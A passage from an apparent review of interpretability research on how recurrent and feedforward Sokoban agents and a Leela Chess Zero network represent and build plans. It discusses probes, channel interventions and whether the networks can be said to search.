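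Changing the agent's own planned steps worked 7.1% of the time on average and 20.7% in the best case, although this was the easier intervention in the handcrafted levels. This is probably because the agent's path matters only when it isn't pushing a box. In the handcrafted levels the agent first had a long walk to the boxes, while on hard levels its steps mostly follow from the pushes it has planned.

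The network can also change its plan after forming it. On a nearly empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues used the probe to force a box along a detour for four steps. When they stopped, the network computed a simpler route from the box's new position instead of completing the detour.

### How the DRC builds a route

Bush and colleagues drew the probe's predictions as arrows on the board and followed them from tick to tick. The arrows usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grow forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several can grow at once. In one level, the network first plans the obvious short route for a box, which is blocked, and then replaces it with a longer one. In another, it changes the planned target for the leftmost box. The network also adapts its plan when the researchers make walls appear or disappear during a level, which never happened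 in training.

These pictures show how a plan develops but not which weights produce it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 output channels of a trained DRC(3,3), 32 in each layer. Of the 59 channels that hold planned routes, they labelled 20 as box pushes in a single direction, 10 as agent steps in a single direction, and 29 as mixtures. In a channel for pushing boxes right, a strong activation on a square means that a box there will go right, so the plan can be read without a probe. Directly changing the box channels redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the best-case figure for the probe.

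Suppose a box has to go two squares down and two squares right to reach a target. The weights from the board image to the box channels respond to boxes and targets. At the first tick, they activate a few squares leading away from the box and a few leading into the target, so the route starts forming at both ends.

The recurrent weights then extend the planned route. A box that the agent pushes down lands one square lower, so a strong activation in a "down" channel raises the same channel on the square below. Other weights extend the route backward from the target. A box that reaches the target by moving right must have come from the left, so the activation near the target spreads to the left. A third group of weights makes turns by passing activation between channels for different directions, such as from "down" to "right". The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning,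 so a route tends to turn only when it can't continue straight. Together, these weights amount to a partial model of the game's rules, which the network learned from reward alone.

Without a stopping signal, the two halves of the route would run past the box and the target. The encoder and the channels that mark target positions add negative values on the box and target squares, which cancel the overshoot. Walls also produce negative values.

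The same weights let the network back out of a dead end. In a 20 by 20 test level, the route growing backward from the target reached a junction where it could go straight or turn. It went straight, because the weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, and ended at a wall. The negative value at the wall then spread back towards the junction through the weights that normally extend a route forward from a box, which run in the opposite direction to the ones that had built this route. This weakened the straight branch until the turning branch could grow and connect with the route coming from the box.

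To test this explanation, the team made the negative values at the wall positive. The network then planned a route through the wall. They repeated the test on 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan lost more than half its strength just after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for channels that represent distant moves and 48.9% for channels that represent moves in the near future. The team expected a lower figure for the near-term channels because negative values there also have other functions.

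One of these functions is to choose between directions. On any square, a strong near-term activation for one direction suppresses the others, so small differences quickly become large. In a level where going down then right was as good as going right then down, both routes were active at the first tick, but only one remained about two steps later. When the team removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. The right pattern of positive and negative weights for this competition was in place after 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total.

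Suppressing all but one direction would be a problem when two boxes cross the same square at different times. If one box has to go right from a square and another later has to go down from it, the network has to represent both pushes. It stores the later one in a long-term channel, which isn't part of the competition between directions. Until the agent makes the first push, the near-term "right" channel inhibits the near-term "down" channel. The inhibition then ends, and the later push moves into the near-term "down" channel.

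The box route also determines where the agent must go. To push a box down, the agent has to stand above it, so the network copies the "down" route for boxes into an agent channel, shifted up by one square. The agent channels then extend their paths to reach the box. After each move, the new picture of the board cancels the part of the plan the agent has just carried out.

On the 20 by 20 level, the route grew 7 to 10 squares from each end during the first four environment steps. The network applies its recurrent layers 36 times in four steps, and each application could in principle extend a route by one square, so the route grew at roughly a quarter of the maximum speed or less. The network therefore did much less useful serial computation than its number of layers would allow. The route still grew fast enough to connect a box and a target up to 20 squares apart along it, which is farther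 than most pushes on a normal board require.

The team found similar channels and weights in four other DRC(3,3) networks that they trained from different starting weights, so the mechanism isn't specific to one training run. Their account doesn't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why slightly changing an obstacle or moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan.

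### Is this search, or one plan that improves?

Bush and colleagues describe the DRC's method as similar to parallel bidirectional search, a classical technique that searches forward from the start and backward from the goal until the two searches meet. They also think the network evaluates its plans, because it drops blocked routes and reassigns boxes to other targets.

Taufeeque and colleagues were more cautious in the replication. They defined a plan as a sequence of future actions. By their definition, a network searches only if it produces several such plans, finished or not, estimates how well each would turn out, and picks the one with the best estimate. They concluded, with low confidence, that DRC(3,3) does not search in this sense. On this view, the network holds one plan at a time and keeps improving it with learned rules of thumb.

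The team's main evidence against search was that they could not find a value for each plan. A probe on the whole board's activations explained at least 97.7% of the variance in the critic's estimate of future reward, but it may simply count the squares that the agent still has to visit, which nearly determines the remaining reward. Probes on single squares explained between 41% and 79%, and the team saw no pattern in them that matched the values of competing plans. The DRC's need for thinking time was also only weakly related to the effort of A\*, which counted against search, although a search with a different heuristic could produce the same result.

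However, probes trained on the moves the agent eventually made are poorly suited to finding plans it rejected. If the network represents two routes and the agent takes one, any trace of the other makes the probe's predictions worse, so training leads the probe to ignore it. If the probe's output shows no second plan, that is therefore only weak evidence that the network never had one.

Reading the channels directly avoids this problem and reveals competing routes. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, by several of the same researchers, describes the algorithm as bidirectional search. In the level with two equally good routes, two partial plans exist at once and a mechanism selects between them. This removes part of the earlier objection, but it doesn't show whether the network evaluates the routes or just keeps the one with the stronger activation.

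The follow-up study argues that the strength of the activation works like a value. Targets raise it, obstacles lower it, both effects spread along the route, and the network chooses the route with the stronger activation. But an experiment in the same study shows that this "value" differs from the reward. The network started with two unfinished routes for one box, 13 and 7 squares long, each two squares short of the target. It chose the longer one because that route's activation was stronger when it arrived. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one still two, the network chose the shorter route. Training penalized the agent for every step, so a good estimate of reward should have favoured the shorter route both times. In ordinary play the network usually prefers short routes because they connect first.

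A method that chooses the first route to connect can still count as search. Breadth-first search, a standard textbook algorithm, also finds a shortest path by reaching nearby squares first, and it never compares the values of complete paths. The replication's definition would exclude it, so part of the disagreement is about what "search" means.

The evidence that the DRC searches is good for single-box routes but much weaker for complete solutions. The known mechanism finds a route for an individual box, which is fairly easy on one small board because there are at most 64 squares to consider. The harder part is how the boxes interact, which a program like A\* handles by examining positions of the whole board. The DRC deals with some of these interactions, since it can store two pushes from the same square in the right order, reassign boxes to targets and resist certain deadlocks. But neither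 team has shown that the network compares alternative sequences of pushes involving several boxes.

The follow-up study's claim about safety also depends on the argument for treating activation strength as a value. The study presents the DRC as an existing mesa-optimiser, a learned system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning, with a learned value that ignores route length. But a network could behave in the same way by extending routes from targets and selecting the one with the strongest activation, without representing how good any outcome is.

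### The ResNet's plan

In the replication, a box-direction probe on the ResNet reached an F1 score of 84.5%, close to the DRC's 86.4%. The ResNet probe predicted moves 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the two networks represent long-term plans in similar ways, but that the ResNet is worse at finding correct plans.

The two F1 scores can't be used to rank the networks, because the ResNet's comes from medium levels and the DRC's from hard ones. The ResNet's probe also had more input. It read the activations after each of the 18 ReLUs, or 1,024 numbers per square, compared with 192 for the DRC's probe. The appendix gives no raw-observation baseline for the ResNet, so it is unclear how much of the 84.5% a probe could have reached from the board alone.

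Even on identical levels, F1 would not measure how good the plans are, because each probe predicts what its own agent will do. An agent that consistently carries out bad plans is just as predictable as one that carries out good ones. The ResNet solved only 59.9% of the medium levels that supplied the probe's data. The probe for the small recurrent network DRC(1,1) had an F1 of 72.3% on medium levels, well below the ResNet's F1. It had fewer activations as input, but the result does not support the idea that only a recurrent network can represent a long plan.

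Separate probes on each of the nine residual blocks, counted here as layers, showed where the ResNet's plan develops. The F1 score rose through layers 1 to 4, reaching 63.9%. The probe on all layers together did much better, and the researchers suggest this is because different layers compute different parts of the plan. The larger probe might also have combined partial results in a way the network does not. Either way, the network seems to do much of its planning in the first half of its 27 convolutions.

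The ResNet's plan did not improve over environment steps. This is expected, since the network carries no state from one step to the next, but it makes the ResNet a useful control for the DRC. If plans became much easier to read just because less of the level remained, the ResNet's scores should have risen too. The result makes it more likely that carried state caused the improvement Anokhin and colleagues saw in their two-layer agent, although they measured recall on different levels.

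A plan that a probe can predict may still have no effect on the ResNet's moves. The replication's introduction calls the ResNet's plan representation causal, but its appendix reports only predictions and no intervention on this network. In what they call preliminary work, Bush and colleagues did intervene on a different ResNet, with 24 residual blocks of two convolutions each (48 in all) and 32 channels throughout, trained for 250 million steps.

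In this ResNet, the probe for box pushes improved until about block 10 and then became less accurate, while the probe for the agent's own steps improved until about block 16. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network first computes where the boxes should go and then how the agent must walk. DRC(9,1), which runs nine different layers once per step, showed a similar order, with box plans in layers 6 to 8 and agent plans in layers 8 and 9, so the order doesn't depend on recurrence. It follows from the game, since where the agent must stand depends on which way it will push.

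The team also printed the ResNet's plan after each of the first ten blocks in four levels. The plan was correct by block 10 in two of the four. Routes again grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, and the network sometimes changed a box's target between blocks. In one level, the plan first sent both boxes on the left to the same target. A few blocks later, it sent one of them to a target farther away, leaving the nearer one for the box that could reach only that target. These changes look much like the DRC's revisions from tick to tick, but four examples are too few to show how often they happen.

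Bush and colleagues ran the interventions on the same handcrafted levels as before and multiplied the probe's vectors by four because the original size was not enough. Interventions on the first block worked very well for both the agent's path and the box's route. In later blocks, they worked better for the agent's path than for the box's route, which fits the order in which the two plans develop.

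The success at the first block is harder to interpret, because the probes were more accurate in later blocks. The researchers suggest that the network forms a rough plan at once and then refines it, so an early change has the greatest effect. But the first block's activations also carry the board layout to the rest of the network. A strong change there might alter the layout that later blocks receive, for example by making a free square resemble an obstacle, and the network would then plan correctly for a board that differs from the real one. Comparing the probe's readings for walls and boxes before and after the intervention would help distinguish these explanations.

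So there is some causal evidence for a plan in a feedforward Sokoban agent, though much less than for the DRC. Applying the replication's method for single moves to its own ResNet, on the same hard levels, would allow a direct comparison with the DRC's 49.3%.

### Look-ahead in a chess network without recurrence

Recurrence is not necessary for looking a few moves ahead in chess. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network that proposes moves in the chess program Leela Chess Zero. It is a 15-layer transformer with no carried state, and they ran it without the program's usual search. In difficult puzzles, they replaced the activations on one square at a time with activations from a slightly altered position. Replacing those on the square where the player's second move would land had an unusually large effect,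 and could cut the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. A probe predicted this second move with 92% accuracy, while the same type of probe found its landing square only 15% of the time in an untrained copy of the network. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found weaker signs of the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves, and evidence that the network considers alternative lines, but could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found thousands of puzzles in which the middle layers had the correct solution and look-ahead worked normally, but later layers replaced that solution with a safer move. Steering the network away from safe play recovered 71.7% of these solutions. The network has about 85 times as many parameters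 as DRC(3,3) and learned from the results of an explicit search program, so these findings don't show that a small feedforward network could learn plans of 30 or more moves from reward alone.
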